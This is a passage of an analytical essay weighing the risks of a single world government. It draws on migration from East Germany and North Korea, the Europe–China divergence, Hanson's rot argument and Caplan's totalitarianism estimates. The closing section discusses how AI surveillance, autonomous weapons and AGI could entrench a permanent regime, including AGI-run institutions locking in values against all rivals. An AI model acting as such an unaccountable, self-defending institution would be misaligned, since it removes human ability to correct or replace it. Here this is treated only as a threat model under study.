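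Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The chance of dictatorship within a century would then be about 63 per cent, since 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.37. Somin gives the chance as 37 per cent, which is actually the chance that democracy survives, so the correct figure makes his argument stronger. A separate democratic state with the same yearly risk would be just as likely to fall, but its people could flee to states that had not fallen, and those states might help them to restore democracy.

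### Who can leave, and who benefits when they do

Somin's argument works best when people can move freely, but many can't. Only about 4 per cent of people live outside the country where they were born. Many of the others are content at home, but many could not afford the journey or would not get a visa. Dictatorships prevent some people from leaving, but democracies' immigration limits stop far more people from moving. Somin wants to lower these barriers. He admits that a world government might do so by letting people move between its provinces, but he doubts that it would.

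Competition between states is also uneven, because money moves more easily than people. Milner and Keohane, whom Gehlbach quotes, observe that owners of capital can increase their political influence by threatening to leave. A farm labourer without a passport cannot make that threat. A government competing for investment therefore has good reason to please investors, and may do so at the labourer's expense. This is one reason to doubt Somin's complaint that the proposed 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational firms would suppress healthy competition between states.

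Emigration may also remove the people who would have led a reform. This objection is serious where protest has some chance of success, but weaker where protesters are quickly imprisoned, because would-be reformers could do little by staying. Mueller, in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989*, argues that leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under authoritarian rule.

### Why North Korea has not changed

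The Kim family has kept power in North Korea despite a far richer neighbour and a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and perhaps many more. South Korea treats North Koreans as its own citizens, much as West Germany treated East Germans. But only some 34,000 have settled in the South since the Korean War ended in 1953, out of a population now about 26 million. East Germany lost nearly ten times as many people in 1953 alone.

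Most people who escape North Korea go through China, because mines and soldiers block the border with South Korea. China sends back those it catches, and the North Korean government punishes them. North Koreans have no neighbour that will let them through, as Hungary did for East Germans in 1989.

The government also tries to keep out foreign information. It supplies radios fixed to official stations, and a 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing South Korean films. Smugglers still bring some films from China on memory sticks, so many North Koreans probably know that the South is richer. But they can do little with this knowledge when they cannot leave or safely discuss it with a neighbour.

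A richer neighbour may even make rulers less willing to reform, if they fear that it will absorb their state. East Germany's rulers opened the Wall, and within a year their state had ceased to exist because its people had joined the richer Germany next door. The Kims have good reason to expect the same if they open North Korea to the South. Hungary's communists could open their country knowing that it would survive and that they might even still govern it. Deng could likewise copy Japan without fearing that China would become part of it.

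Technology from abroad has also strengthened the North Korean regime. It obtained uranium centrifuges from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and its nuclear weapons now make an invasion much less likely. Still, food aid and smuggled grain from abroad kept many North Koreans alive during and after the famine.

Bostrom claims only that these processes limit certain kinds of failures, so North Korea does not refute him, but it does show how much the processes depend on. Emigrants need a way out and a country that will take them, and the people who stay need reliable news of how others live. The rulers must also be open to persuasion, as China's were after Mao, or too weak to hold on, as East Germany's were without Soviet troops. A ruler who is neither can usually close the border and jam the broadcasts, so outside help is weakest against the worst governments. A singleton would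 lose the most if its government were bad but its rulers could still be persuaded, as China's could in 1978. Under the worst kind of singleton, people would mainly lose the chance of escape, which few North Koreans have had but millions of East Germans used.

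## Did political division help Europe and unity hold China back?

The cases so far each concern one failing state over a few decades. A singleton might last for centuries, so the very long-term record of divided and united regions also matters. Since the eighteenth century, writers on this question have mostly compared Europe, which has had many states since the fall of Rome, with China, which has usually had one.

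### What Hume and Gibbon argued

In *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742), the Scottish philosopher David Hume claimed that nothing favours learning more than a group of independent neighbouring states that trade with each other. One obvious reason is that each state wants to match the others, but Hume put more weight on how small territories limit political power and intellectual authority.

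He thought that a tyrant in a large state can begin by oppressing a distant province, because most people elsewhere will not notice. People in one discontented province do not know that others are discontented too, so none dare to rebel first. In a small state, everyone soon hears of an injustice, and people see enough of their ruler to know that he is an ordinary man.

A great reputation can also stop people from thinking for themselves. The philosophy of Descartes swept France in the late seventeenth century, but scholars in other countries were less impressed and soon found its weak points. Foreigners likewise gave Newton's theory its harshest examination. Hume believed that science had advanced so slowly in China partly because the teaching of Confucius had spread through one vast empire and nobody had the courage to dispute it.

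In Hume's account, political division did little for learning in the Middle Ages. Europe had many kings, but a single Church controlled schools on both sides of their borders and allowed only the philosophy of Aristotle.

In a footnote, Hume also asks why China was so well governed if it had no rivals. He answers that its only neighbours were the "Tartars", the peoples of the northern steppe, and that the Great Wall and China's huge population seemed enough protection against them. The emperors therefore neglected their army. It became too weak to put down a general uprising, so they had to prevent one by keeping their governors within the law. Hume underrated the danger from the north, since the Manchus had taken Beijing only a century earlier. But he was right that a ruler without foreign enemies may be weak at home, although a singleton, by definition, could not be weak in this way.

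In *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*, the historian Edward Gibbon also argued that division made Europe less dependent on luck in its rulers. The happiness of a hundred million Romans had depended on one or two men, who might be children. The Europe of his own day had twelve kingdoms, three republics and many smaller states, so there was a better chance that at least one had a capable ruler. Gibbon also thought that fear and shame before their neighbours restrained tyrants, and that rivalry sped up progress in knowledge and industry. He added that an invader from the steppe would have to beat the Russians, Germans, French and British in turn, and that even if he succeeded, the survivors could sail to America.

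Having more rulers does not make the average ruler better. If one in ten rulers is capable, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one of fifteen governments has a capable ruler, but most people will probably still live under rulers who are not. They benefit only by copying the well-run state, getting its help or moving there.

Gibbon thought a Roman who had angered the emperor could not escape by moving elsewhere. In a 1776 passage reprinted by Liberty Fund, a publisher of classic political texts, he wrote that for such a person "to resist was fatal, and it was impossible to fly."

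### Why a threat from one side favours an empire

Hume attributed Europe's division to its seas, rivers and mountains. Mountains alone are a poor explanation, since 33 per cent of China is mountainous and only 6 per cent of Europe is (Koyama 2021, *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*). Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, look instead at where invaders came from. China had one very dangerous frontier, in the north, where mounted nomads could raid farmland and then retreat into grassland that had no towns to capture. Western Europe had weaker enemies on several sides, including Vikings from the north, Arabs from the south and Magyars from the east.

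Their model treats a continent as a line with people spread evenly along it. Invaders attack one end or both, and do less damage further inland. Each ruler chooses where to put his capital and how strong an army to base there. An army of strength M costs θM², so doubling its strength quadruples its cost. At a distance t from the capital, its strength falls to M − βt², where β measures how hard it is to send troops a long way. If the whole continent yields taxes of y, a ruler with a share s of it tries to maximize sy − θM², the amount he has left after paying for his army. Where two states share the line, the border settles where their armies are equally strong. Rulers also have to keep a certain share of the continent's people safe from the invaders, or a revolution overthrows them all.

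Suppose the continent yields 100 in taxes and holding a single dangerous frontier costs 60. An empire that rules all of it can pay this and have 40 left. A state that rules only the half next to the frontier collects only 50, so it goes bankrupt. It also has to defend its other border against a neighbour that is further from the invaders. A severe threat from one side therefore ruins small states but not large ones.

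An empire threatened at both ends has to guard two frontiers from one capital. If the capital is in the middle, each frontier is half the line's length away. If two states have capitals a quarter of the way in from each end, each capital is half as far from its frontier, so their armies lose a quarter as much strength on the way. When distance weakens armies severely (a high β), as it did before railways, two states can therefore defend the continent with fewer resources than one empire.

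Unity also leads to lower taxes. An emperor with no rivals inside the continent needs an army only against outsiders, so his cheapest policy is to protect some of his subjects and cut taxes to keep the rest from rebelling. Rival states need big armies to hold their land against each other. If those armies protect enough people to prevent a revolution, their rulers have no reason to cut taxes. Families with more money left after tax have more children, so in peacetime population grows faster under the empire. But the empire leaves more of its territory undefended, so it suffers heavier losses when outsiders invade.

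### Nomadic attacks, taxes and population

Ko and colleagues tested the first part of the theory using records of nomadic attacks on China over about two thousand years, up to 1839. China was under one government in 59 per cent of the decades, and nomads attacked two or three times in an average decade. An extra attack was associated with a 1.2 percentage point lower chance of unity in the same decade, but a roughly 2 point higher chance in the next. This makes sense if an invasion first breaks up states and then pushes the survivors to unite. Because unity tends to persist, small effects accumulate. In the long run, each extra attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 point higher chance of unity, or 8.3 points when estimated with a method that accounts for the possibility that disunity invites attacks.

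These figures show that attacks tended to come before unification, but not that they caused it. As a further check, Ko and colleagues used droughts and floods, because drought drove hungry nomads to raid. The resulting estimate was much larger, at 20.4 points, but they warn against relying on it because bad weather could also have weakened Chinese governments by ruining harvests. They could not run the same test for Europe because they had only one count of states per century there.

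The tax figures fit the model well. In 1750 European governments collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person, and China's collected about 12. These taxes equalled 27 per cent of the cost of bare subsistence in Europe and 6 per cent in China.

War was more common in Europe, but the deadliest wars happened in China. Before 1750, Europe had two wars that killed more than five million people and China had five. These estimates are rough, and most of the victims died of hunger and disease. China's population fell by about 30 million, to 75 million, between 1223 and 1292, the period of the Mongol conquest. It may have fallen again, by up to a quarter, when the Mongol dynasty collapsed in the following century. After the fall of Rome, Europe's population collapsed across the continent only once, during the Black Death of the fourteenth century, and political division did not stop the plague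 from crossing borders.

The timing also supports the theory. The populations of China and Europe fluctuated about equally before about AD 400, when both regions had empires, and from 400 to 600, when both were divided. China's population became more volatile only after China reunited while Europe stayed divided.

Some of China's apparent population losses reflect poor counting. According to official records, the population fell from more than 50 million to 7 million after the Han dynasty collapsed in the third century. But a collapsing government can't keep a good census, and Ko and colleagues prefer an estimate of 23 million.

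A harder problem is that China had both a single government and the more dangerous neighbour. Mongol horsemen might have killed just as many people in a divided China. In the model, unity and the stronger threat both make population more volatile, and comparing the two regions cannot show how much each contributed.

### Finding another ruler who says yes

The model leaves out inventions and ideas, which were Hume's main concern. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *Creativity, Diversity, and Technological Development*, argues that European thinkers could move too freely for any single ruler to control them. They also wrote for readers across the continent, in a network of scholars known as the Republic of Letters, so a thinker who lost his king's favour could keep most of his audience.

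The Church condemned Galileo in 1633 and banned his *Dialogue*. A column in VoxEU recounts that a publisher in Strasbourg republished the book in 1635, and that another in Leiden printed his last major work in 1638. But Galileo himself spent the rest of his life under house arrest. Spinoza's publisher worked in Amsterdam but put "Hamburg" on a title page to mislead the censors.

Europe's censors were as intolerant as any, but they could not work together. Some were Protestant and others Catholic, and they could not agree on who the heretics were, according to a passage by Mokyr quoted in The Roots of Progress. In China, the ruling elite kept control of intellectual life, according to a summary of Mokyr's book *A Culture of Growth*. Koyama adds that the Qing dynasty (1644–1912) persecuted writers in "literary inquisitions".

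Mokyr thinks Europe's freedom was precarious. The blog post *Mokyr on Enlightenment* (2017) quotes his view that "fairly minor rewrites of history" could have put the continent under an intolerant Catholic regime. This could have happened without the states merging, if they had all enforced the same doctrine, as in Hume's account of the Middle Ages. Bostrom describes a kind of singleton that has no ruler, only a moral code that everyone follows. It could suppress ideas in the same way while leaving every border in place.

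The historian Walter Scheidel argues more broadly in *Escape from Rome* that the lasting absence of empire in Europe after Rome was the single most important precondition for modern economic growth. Rome ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's people, and no later power ruled more than about 20 per cent. European kings were too weak to command, so they had to bargain with nobles, towns and merchants, which produced parliaments and other checks on royal power. Scheidel also examines seven later occasions when somebody might have built a new empire, from the sixth-century attempt to reconquer the western provinces to Napoleon. He concludes that no small change in events would have brought success. If he and Mokyr are both right, small changes in events could have ended Europe's freedom of thought but not its political division.

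Projects could also find a second backer. Columbus asked the king of Portugal for ships, was turned down, and went to Spain. The Spanish crown paid for his voyage because it worried about Portuguese competition, according to The Christian Century's review of Scheidel's book.

The usual contrast is with the Ming voyages. Between 1405 and 1433, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven enormous fleets across the Indian Ocean, the later ones as far as East Africa. Then opinion at court changed and the voyages stopped. Scheidel, whom Koyama quotes, calls them "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making", because a single court started them, at great expense and for no material gain, and then ended them.

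Stopping the Ming voyages may have been sensible if they gained nothing, but it was a loss that nobody else in China could try a different kind of voyage. A merchant with a cheaper plan had no other government to ask, and the Ming court banned private overseas trade for most of the period before 1567, although smugglers often ignored the ban. In Europe, when the Portuguese king turned Columbus away, Columbus could still ask other rulers.

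But when states compete, a project that everyone ought to refuse can also find a second backer. European rivalry brought conquest, slavery and epidemics to the Americas, and most of the people there died. Scheidel himself says in Rorotoko that division caused a lot of suffering within Europe and around the world.

### The wars, and the regions that do not fit

In an interview with Stanford University (2019), Scheidel also acknowledges that division harmed Europeans, describing some fifteen centuries of conflict up to the Second World War. Gibbon called the European wars of his time "temperate and undecisive". Less than twenty years later, revolutionary France went to war with its neighbours. The fighting lasted until 1815 and killed several million people.

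The count of five terrible wars in China and two in Europe stops at 1750. A century later, the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war inside united China, killed perhaps 20 million people. The two world wars, in which rival states used industrial weapons, killed more than 70 million. Unity did not keep the peace in China, but rival states can do each other more harm as their weapons improve. Division has therefore been more harmful since 1800 than Europe's earlier record suggests.

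If political division were enough to cause an industrial revolution, other divided regions should have had one too. A review in Reason mentions that Southeast Asia was also rarely under one empire, yet it did not industrialise first. Neither did India, which had many states for long periods. One reply is that Europe combined many states with a single community of scholars, and India had no equivalent. This is plausible, but the condition about scholars was added after it was known that Europe had industrialised first.

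The size of the states may matter too. The city-states of classical Greece grew richer for several centuries, and average income in fifteenth-century Italy was at a level Britain did not reach until after 1800. But Koyama points out that cities this rich attracted attacks from larger powers and eventually could not afford to defend themselves. Europe's later medium-sized states could. The theory now requires many medium-sized states with a shared culture. Each condition is reasonable, but almost nowhere besides early modern Europe meets all of them, so there are few other cases on which to test the theory.

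The benefits of division also took a very long time to appear. Europe was already divided in 600, yet for centuries afterwards much of it was poorer than the most advanced parts of Asia, and Britain did not industrialise until the late eighteenth century.

China was often inventive. The Han and Tang dynasties each ruled a united China for most of their time, and paper came into use under the Han, and woodblock printing and gunpowder under the Tang. Under the Song dynasty, from 960 to 1279, the Chinese also had paper money, movable type and the magnetic compass. The historian Eric Jones, whom Ko and colleagues quote, thought China came "within a hair's breadth of industrializing" in the fourteenth century.

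The Song period is hard to use as evidence for either side. The dynasty never ruled all of China, and it had strong rivals in the north and lost half its territory to them in 1127. Koyama also cites the historian Tonio Andrade, who argues that China was often divided and at war before 1683, and that East and West differed less in military technology than people suppose. Someone who credits rivalry for progress can therefore count Song inventions as evidence too.

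Ko and colleagues suggest another reason these bursts of growth did not last. Before modern records, most technical knowledge was in people's heads. It grew slowly with the population, but a war that killed a third of the people could quickly wipe out skills. On this account, China was as inventive as Europe but lost more of what it had learned.

All these arguments rest on very few cases. Europe and China also differed in religion, in writing, in how they chose officials and in their access to the Americas. Scheidel replies that the rival explanations depend on division too, since Europeans would not, for instance, have built overseas empires without competitors to outdo. He may be right, but his reply makes the theory even harder to refute. Koyama finds Scheidel fairly persuasive and has stressed division in his own work. Yet he concedes that nobody can say "how much it mattered", and that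 scholars have studied India and the Middle East much less closely. Division probably did help Europe, mainly by protecting unpopular ideas, but we cannot tell from the evidence whether it was the main cause of Europe's later wealth or one of many.

### Empires that still had neighbours

Neither Rome nor China was a singleton. The Mongols and later the Manchus conquered China and founded new dynasties. The Chinese took up Buddhism from India and grew maize and sweet potatoes from the Americas, and in 1839 the Qing court began to learn from British warships how far it had fallen behind. Even Gibbon's Romans could sometimes escape the empire. Priscus, who visited Attila's court with a Roman embassy in 449, met a Greek merchant who had settled among the Huns and preferred life there to Roman taxes and law courts.

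China's record may understate what a singleton would lose, because when China failed to industrialise, Europe did, and China could later buy the results. A singleton would have no other state to buy from. Gibbon's argument about luck works better for inventions than for rulers, because a good ruler mostly helps his own subjects, while an invention needs to succeed in only one place before everyone can copy it.

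Foreign invaders caused much of the devastation that makes China look fragile, and a singleton would face no such invaders. In the model of Ko and colleagues, an empire without outside enemies spends nothing on its army, while rival states still pay for theirs. Ordinary people might not share in the savings, though. The emperor in the model cuts taxes only to calm subjects he has left exposed to invaders, so without invaders he has no reason to cut taxes and can keep the savings for himself.

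China's emperors were also much weaker than a singleton would be. They collected little tax, waited weeks for news from distant provinces and could not stop smugglers on the coast. A bad decision in Beijing did less harm because officials could not fully enforce it. Rebels could also overthrow a dynasty. A peasant revolt drove out the Mongols in 1368, and another took Beijing from the Ming in 1644, shortly before the Manchus arrived. A singleton could defeat any such revolt, so bad rule would end only if the singleton reformed or decayed from within.

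## Without rivals, would a bad world government decay or last?

Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, both economists at George Mason University, give almost opposite reasons to fear a government without rivals. Hanson thinks it might decay and drag the rest of civilisation down with it, while Caplan worries that a cruel one might not decay.

### Why a world government might rot

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that some systems renew themselves while others wear out. Life on Earth keeps producing new species and spreading into new places, although each organism ages and dies. He leaves open which kind of system a world government would resemble, but most of his comparisons suggest that it would wear out.

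One cause is growing complexity. Suppose a pension law borrows its definition of income from the tax code, and a housing law borrows it from the pension law. This saves work at the time, but years later, fixing a small mistake in the tax code would change who gets a pension and who gets a flat, so legislators leave it alone. After a few centuries of this, a government may find it very hard to change anything.

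Another cause of decay is the lack of outside pressure. Hanson expects a government that fears no foreign competitor to spend more effort on internal quarrels and on rent seeking, which means gaining income through political favour rather than production. Such a government can also more easily silence critics who might point out the decay.

Some of this could happen without a formal world government. Hanson notes that policy-makers in medicine, finance, aviation and several other fields increasingly belong to one international community and hesitate to depart far from its consensus. Two hundred states can then adopt the same bad policy, leaving no state without it for comparison.

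### Software, laws, firms and empires

Hanson explains the mechanism best when he compares it with software. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines haphazardly, so its parts come to depend on each other and every further change takes more work. Hanson says that tidying up the structure, called refactoring, helps only for a time, and that programmers almost always end up discarding a large program and writing a new one.

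Laws and agencies become entangled in much the same way, but they are harder to replace. A bank can build a new payment system while the old one still runs, then switch over. People who built a new government alongside a singleton would threaten its supremacy, and a singleton by definition can stop them.

Legal codes are a more doubtful example. Justinian, who ruled the eastern Roman Empire in the sixth century, ordered his lawyers to reduce centuries of accumulated law to a single body of texts. Hanson treats this as refactoring. But it also shows that an absolute ruler can simplify a system from within, probably more easily because nobody can veto the changes. Rivalry mattered more later, when Napoleon adapted the code and his conquests spread it across Europe.

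The evidence that firms decay is weaker still. Hanson himself cites research by Madeleine Daepp and colleagues, which found that a firm's risk of dying did not depend on its age. If firms aged as bodies do, old ones would die at a higher rate. Hanson concludes that firms do rot from a finding that older firms grow more slowly. But a supermarket chain with a shop in every town will grow slowly however well its managers run it. A constant death rate does not rule out decay, though, because an old firm's savings and loyal customers may keep it alive while it gets worse at its work.

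Whole industries are a better comparison than single firms, since a singleton would have a monopoly on government. Hanson says that innovation drops sharply when very few firms dominate an industry. The research he cites is about an "inverted U", in which innovation rises with competition up to a point, then falls when competition is so fierce that firms cannot earn back what they spend on research. If states behave like firms, a single world government would innovate less than several competing states would, though two hundred states may do no better than twenty.

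Empires are the closest comparison, because they were governments and some had few serious rivals. Hanson cites *Secular Cycles* (2009), in which Peter Turchin and Sergey Nefedov trace the crises of farming societies largely to internal causes. The population outgrows the land, the elite grows faster than the number of good positions, and the state runs out of money while its leading families fight each other. None of this requires a foreign enemy. Farmland shortages matter much less in an industrial economy, but a world government could still have more ambitious people than offices to give them.

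### Do states become more fragile as they age?

Hanson later added a statistical study to his essay. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) examines how a state's risk of ending changes with age. The researchers built a database of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, according to an article on the website Resilience, and checked it against a second database, Seshat, with 291 political units.

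Their method, survival analysis, takes only the states that reached a given age and calculates what share ended soon afterwards. Suppose a hundred states form and twenty end within fifty years, a risk of 20 per cent. If twenty-four of the remaining eighty end in the next fifty years, the risk has risen to 30 per cent, even though the number of endings has barely changed. If the risk were constant, a state three centuries old would be as likely to end in the next fifty years as a new one. In humans, the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

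States were somewhere in between. Their risk of ending rose steeply for about two hundred years and then levelled off, which allowed a few to last for millennia. Both databases gave similar results. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, who worked on the study, told Washington State University that droughts and other catastrophes are often only triggers, and that a society's internal condition determines whether they bring it down.

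The early rise supports Hanson, but the levelling off is harder to interpret. Old states may stop getting weaker, or the fragile ones may disappear first, keeping the average risk flat even as each surviving state continues to weaken. The early rise could also be partly an illusion. If historians have lost track of many states that lasted only a few years, young states would look safer than they were.

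A bigger difficulty in applying the study to a singleton is that these states had neighbours. Scheffer and colleagues list conquest among the immediate reasons the states ended, along with coups, earthquakes and droughts. A stronger neighbour might conquer a weakened state, but an equally weak singleton would have no neighbours. The study is therefore decent evidence that governments weaken over their first two centuries, but poor evidence that a weakened world government would end.

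### Collective suicide and competent bad government

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson mentions two older worries besides rot. A world government might commit "civilizational suicide", or it might forbid people to settle other planets, perhaps to keep distant colonies from escaping its control. If humanity stayed on one planet, a disaster there could kill everyone.

Hanson compares a civilisation's risk of suicide to that of a person whose mood changes every month, and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To reach the age of 83, this person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. A civilisation needs a far longer run of safe periods to last millions of years. If a world government had a 13 in 100,000 chance of destroying its people in any year, roughly the annual US suicide rate, it would have almost a 99 per cent chance of surviving a century but only about a 27 per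 cent chance of surviving ten thousand years.

Something like collective suicide has happened on a smaller scale. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain because of a prophecy that their ancestors would rise and drive out the British. Tens of thousands starved. But some Xhosa refused to take part, and other peoples in the region did not join in. If a single government had ruled everyone and had the power to enforce such a policy, it might have left nobody able to refuse.

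The comparison with a person's moods probably exaggerates the danger. A government consists of many people, and in a democracy a destructive mood would have to last through elections and court cases before it became policy. No suicidal cult has ever taken control of a country. Having more governments is also not obviously safer. If each can destroy only itself, humanity survives unless all of them do so, but every additional government adds to the risk when each has weapons that could destroy everyone.

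The main worry in the post is a world government that works well but has the wrong goals. Hanson thinks present forms of government are too clumsy to manage a whole planet, and a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. But he also invented futarchy, in which a society chooses measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. If it worked as well as he hopes, it could make a world government practical. If people then gave that government the goal of lasting as long as possible while keeping its residents content, it might prevent any rival from arising while its population lived in great comfort and gradually died out.

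*Dangers of Competent Governance* explains why Hanson expects competent government to make mistakes worse. He suggests that weak governments used to leave room for competition between groups, which weeded out customs that did not help a society survive and grow. Stronger governments can suppress that competition. Societies with good goals would then improve faster, and those with bad goals would decline faster. He expects the good ones to win in the long run, after a possibly painful transition. But that requires several societies. A world with one government has one set of goals, and if they are bad, there is no better society to win.

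### Caplan's dilemma for dictators

*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) reports that regimes that tried to control every part of life killed over 100 million civilians in Russia, Germany, China and elsewhere in the twentieth century. Caplan argues that they needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers.

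The best he can say about these regimes is that the main ones were short-lived. In extracts on the economics website Econlib (2005), he asks whether this was inherent or accidental. If totalitarian rule always ends within a few decades, it is terrible for those who live under it but not a danger to humanity's whole future. If earlier dictators merely had bad luck, a later one could learn from their mistakes and rule for much longer.

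Caplan thinks that whether a bad world government lasts depends mainly on succession. A dictator eventually dies, and his system survives only if the next leaders are as committed to it as he was. The easiest way to keep them committed is to keep them ignorant of life elsewhere. But a state with freer and richer rivals falls behind if its leaders don't understand foreign science, weapons and trade, and some of the leaders it allows to look abroad lose faith in the system.

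Alexander Yakovlev's career illustrates the second danger. The Soviet Union sent him to study at Columbia University in New York in 1958, and he later spent ten years as its ambassador to Canada. He then became one of Gorbachev's closest advisers and a leading architect of the policy of openness. His time abroad was not the only source of his reformist views, since he was already causing trouble at home when Moscow sent him to Canada, partly to get rid of him.

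A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because it could keep its future leaders ignorant without falling behind a rival. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that helps to solve the succession problem as the main technological danger.

His account leaves out a domestic reason for reform, which is the inner circle's fear of the dictator. By the time Stalin died in 1953, the men around him had feared for years that he would have them killed. They arrested and shot his former police chief, Lavrenty Beria, and afterwards mostly stopped killing each other. In 1794, deputies in revolutionary France brought down Robespierre because they thought they might be next. Members of a world dictator's inner circle would have the same motive. The LessWrong post *Singleton* counts both cases among regimes that improved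 from the inside and suggests that dictatorships are not very stable, although it calls this an informal impression.

Exposure to freer countries does not reliably change a dictator's heir either. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland as a teenager and has governed North Korea as harshly as his father did. A hereditary ruler who gives up an ideology he no longer believes in may lose everything his family owns, while a party official who does so may keep his career.

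A tyrannical world government would also have no foreign enemies to blame. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, a commentary on the book within George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, argues that totalitarian regimes keep power by making their subjects fear vicious foreign enemies. A world government would need another threat, but it could easily find one among its own subjects. Stalin blamed failures on "wreckers" inside the country, and Mao told young people that enemies had infiltrated the Communist Party.

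### How likely is a tyranny that lasts a thousand years?

In a passage he reprinted on Econlib, Caplan gives a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He admits that the figure involves guesswork and says he has never lost a night's sleep over the risk.

The notes to the 80,000 Hours article on stable totalitarianism include a longer version of the passage, in which his estimate depends heavily on the number of countries. He lowers the probability to 0.1 per cent if that number does not fall during the next thousand years, and raises it to 25 per cent if it falls to one.

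Caplan puts the risk of such a tyranny at 5 per cent overall and at 25 per cent if the world becomes one country. If nearly all such tyrannies would arise after unification, his estimates imply about a one in five chance that the world unites.

Part of the gap between 0.1 and 25 per cent follows from the definitions, so it is a weaker argument against world government than it looks. A dictator who conquered the world would himself reduce the number of countries to one, so the 25 per cent covers conquest as well as voluntary union. The risk from a federation that democracies founded by agreement could be much lower, but Caplan does not give a separate figure for that case.

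The number of countries has grown over the past two centuries, but a much longer trend runs the other way. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, used an "effective number" of states that gives large states more weight. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each state's share of the world's area or population. If one state held half the world's land and five others held a tenth each, the effective number for these six states would be 1 divided by 0.3, or about 3.3. This number has fallen exponentially over five thousand years. At the same rate, a single world state would appear around the year 3700 by area and 5000 by population. Both dates lie beyond Caplan's thousand years, and any trend projected so far ahead deserves little trust.

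80,000 Hours gives a lower estimate of about 0.3 per cent for roughly the next century. It multiplies a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. The chance of success is low because anyone who tried would face hard technical problems, opposition from citizens and other countries, and changes that nobody can foresee.

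The two estimates are closer than they look, because they cover different periods. If Caplan's 5 per cent is spread evenly over ten centuries, it comes to about 0.5 per cent per century. The estimates also measure different outcomes. An older version of the 80,000 Hours article puts the risk far below Caplan's on the grounds that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be perpetual. But Caplan's estimate requires a regime to last only a thousand years, so one that collapsed after twelve hundred would still count.

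Small changes to the inputs can greatly change such estimates. According to *David Althaus's Shortform*, the article once put the chance that a totalitarian regime would control the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000, roughly a ninetieth of the current figure. Althaus thought the chance of such a regime controlling a substantial part of humanity's future was considerably higher. He also questioned the article's argument that most other countries would have strong incentives to counter the danger.

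That argument matters most when one applies the estimate to a world government. The 5 per cent chance of success is for a dictator who must first gain a decisive advantage over his rivals, but under a world government he would only have to take over an institution that already had one. If his chance of success rose to 25 per cent and the other numbers stayed the same, the total would be about 1.6 per cent, five times the original estimate. The 25 per cent is only an illustration, but the risk would almost certainly go up.

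Lasting a thousand years would still be hard. A regime with a one in two hundred chance of ending each year, roughly the rate at which states disappeared between 1816 and 1945, would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving that long. For an even chance, it would need to cut the yearly risk to about one in 1,400. Rulers have never managed this by ordinary means, so the argument that a world government could be permanent depends heavily on new technology.

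### Technologies that could keep a regime in power

80,000 Hours names three causes that have ended totalitarian regimes: foreign competition, resistance at home and problems of succession. A singleton would have no foreign competitors, but to last, it would need technology to deal with resistance and succession.

Resistance requires people to find each other and organise. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informers in a country of some 16 million, but did not prevent the protests of 1989. It collected more files than anyone could read. A regime could use AI to search every message and camera recording for signs of conspiracy, without needing a large staff who might develop doubts. Better lie detection could also help it test the loyalty of its officials.

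Dictators have also needed soldiers who were willing to shoot. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides during an uprising, and within days the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was dead. Autonomous weapons would not change sides unless somebody else gained control of them, so a ruler who commanded them could keep power with the support of a handful of technicians.

Technology can help dissidents too. In a passage of *The Precipice* (2020) that 80,000 Hours quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord points to the internet and encrypted messages and says the balance between control and freedom may hold. *Singleton* says surveillance seemed to have had very little effect so far in Britain, which had many cameras but remained a democracy. This is weak evidence about a dictatorship, though, because the British government was not trying to use the cameras to abolish elections.

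The succession problem would be less pressing if dictators lived longer. North Korea's founder, Kim Il Sung, tried to extend his life. He paid for longevity research and received blood transfusions from young people, according to 80,000 Hours, but he died in 1994 at 82. Even a treatment that stopped aging would only postpone the problem, since a ruler could still die in an accident or a coup.

In another extract on Econlib, Caplan suggests that a regime could instead control the successors by using genetic tests to keep people who tend to think critically out of the ruling party. It could even breed loyal citizens. He expects the technology to preserve variety if parents control it, because their wishes differ, but a government might use it to remove dissent. His 5 per cent estimate falls to 3 per cent if genetic screening becomes cheap and accurate and parents remain free to choose, but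 rises to 10 per cent if governments regulate it extensively.

A participant in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that any ruling group could keep its character for a hundred generations, because genes reshuffle at every birth and the children of exceptional people tend to be less exceptional. Another participant replies that a regime with advanced genetic engineering could overcome this and could also make the whole population more docile. Both arguments assume that genes strongly influence political loyalty. Genes do have some influence on political views, but it is spread across many genes with small effects, so a genetic test for loyalty would exclude many loyal people and let many sceptics through.

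AI offers a more complete solution, because the successor would not have to be human. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values without change, and to build an institution that competently pursued them for millions of years or longer. They assume that the institution would begin with enough power to defend itself against everyone else, which a singleton would have by definition.

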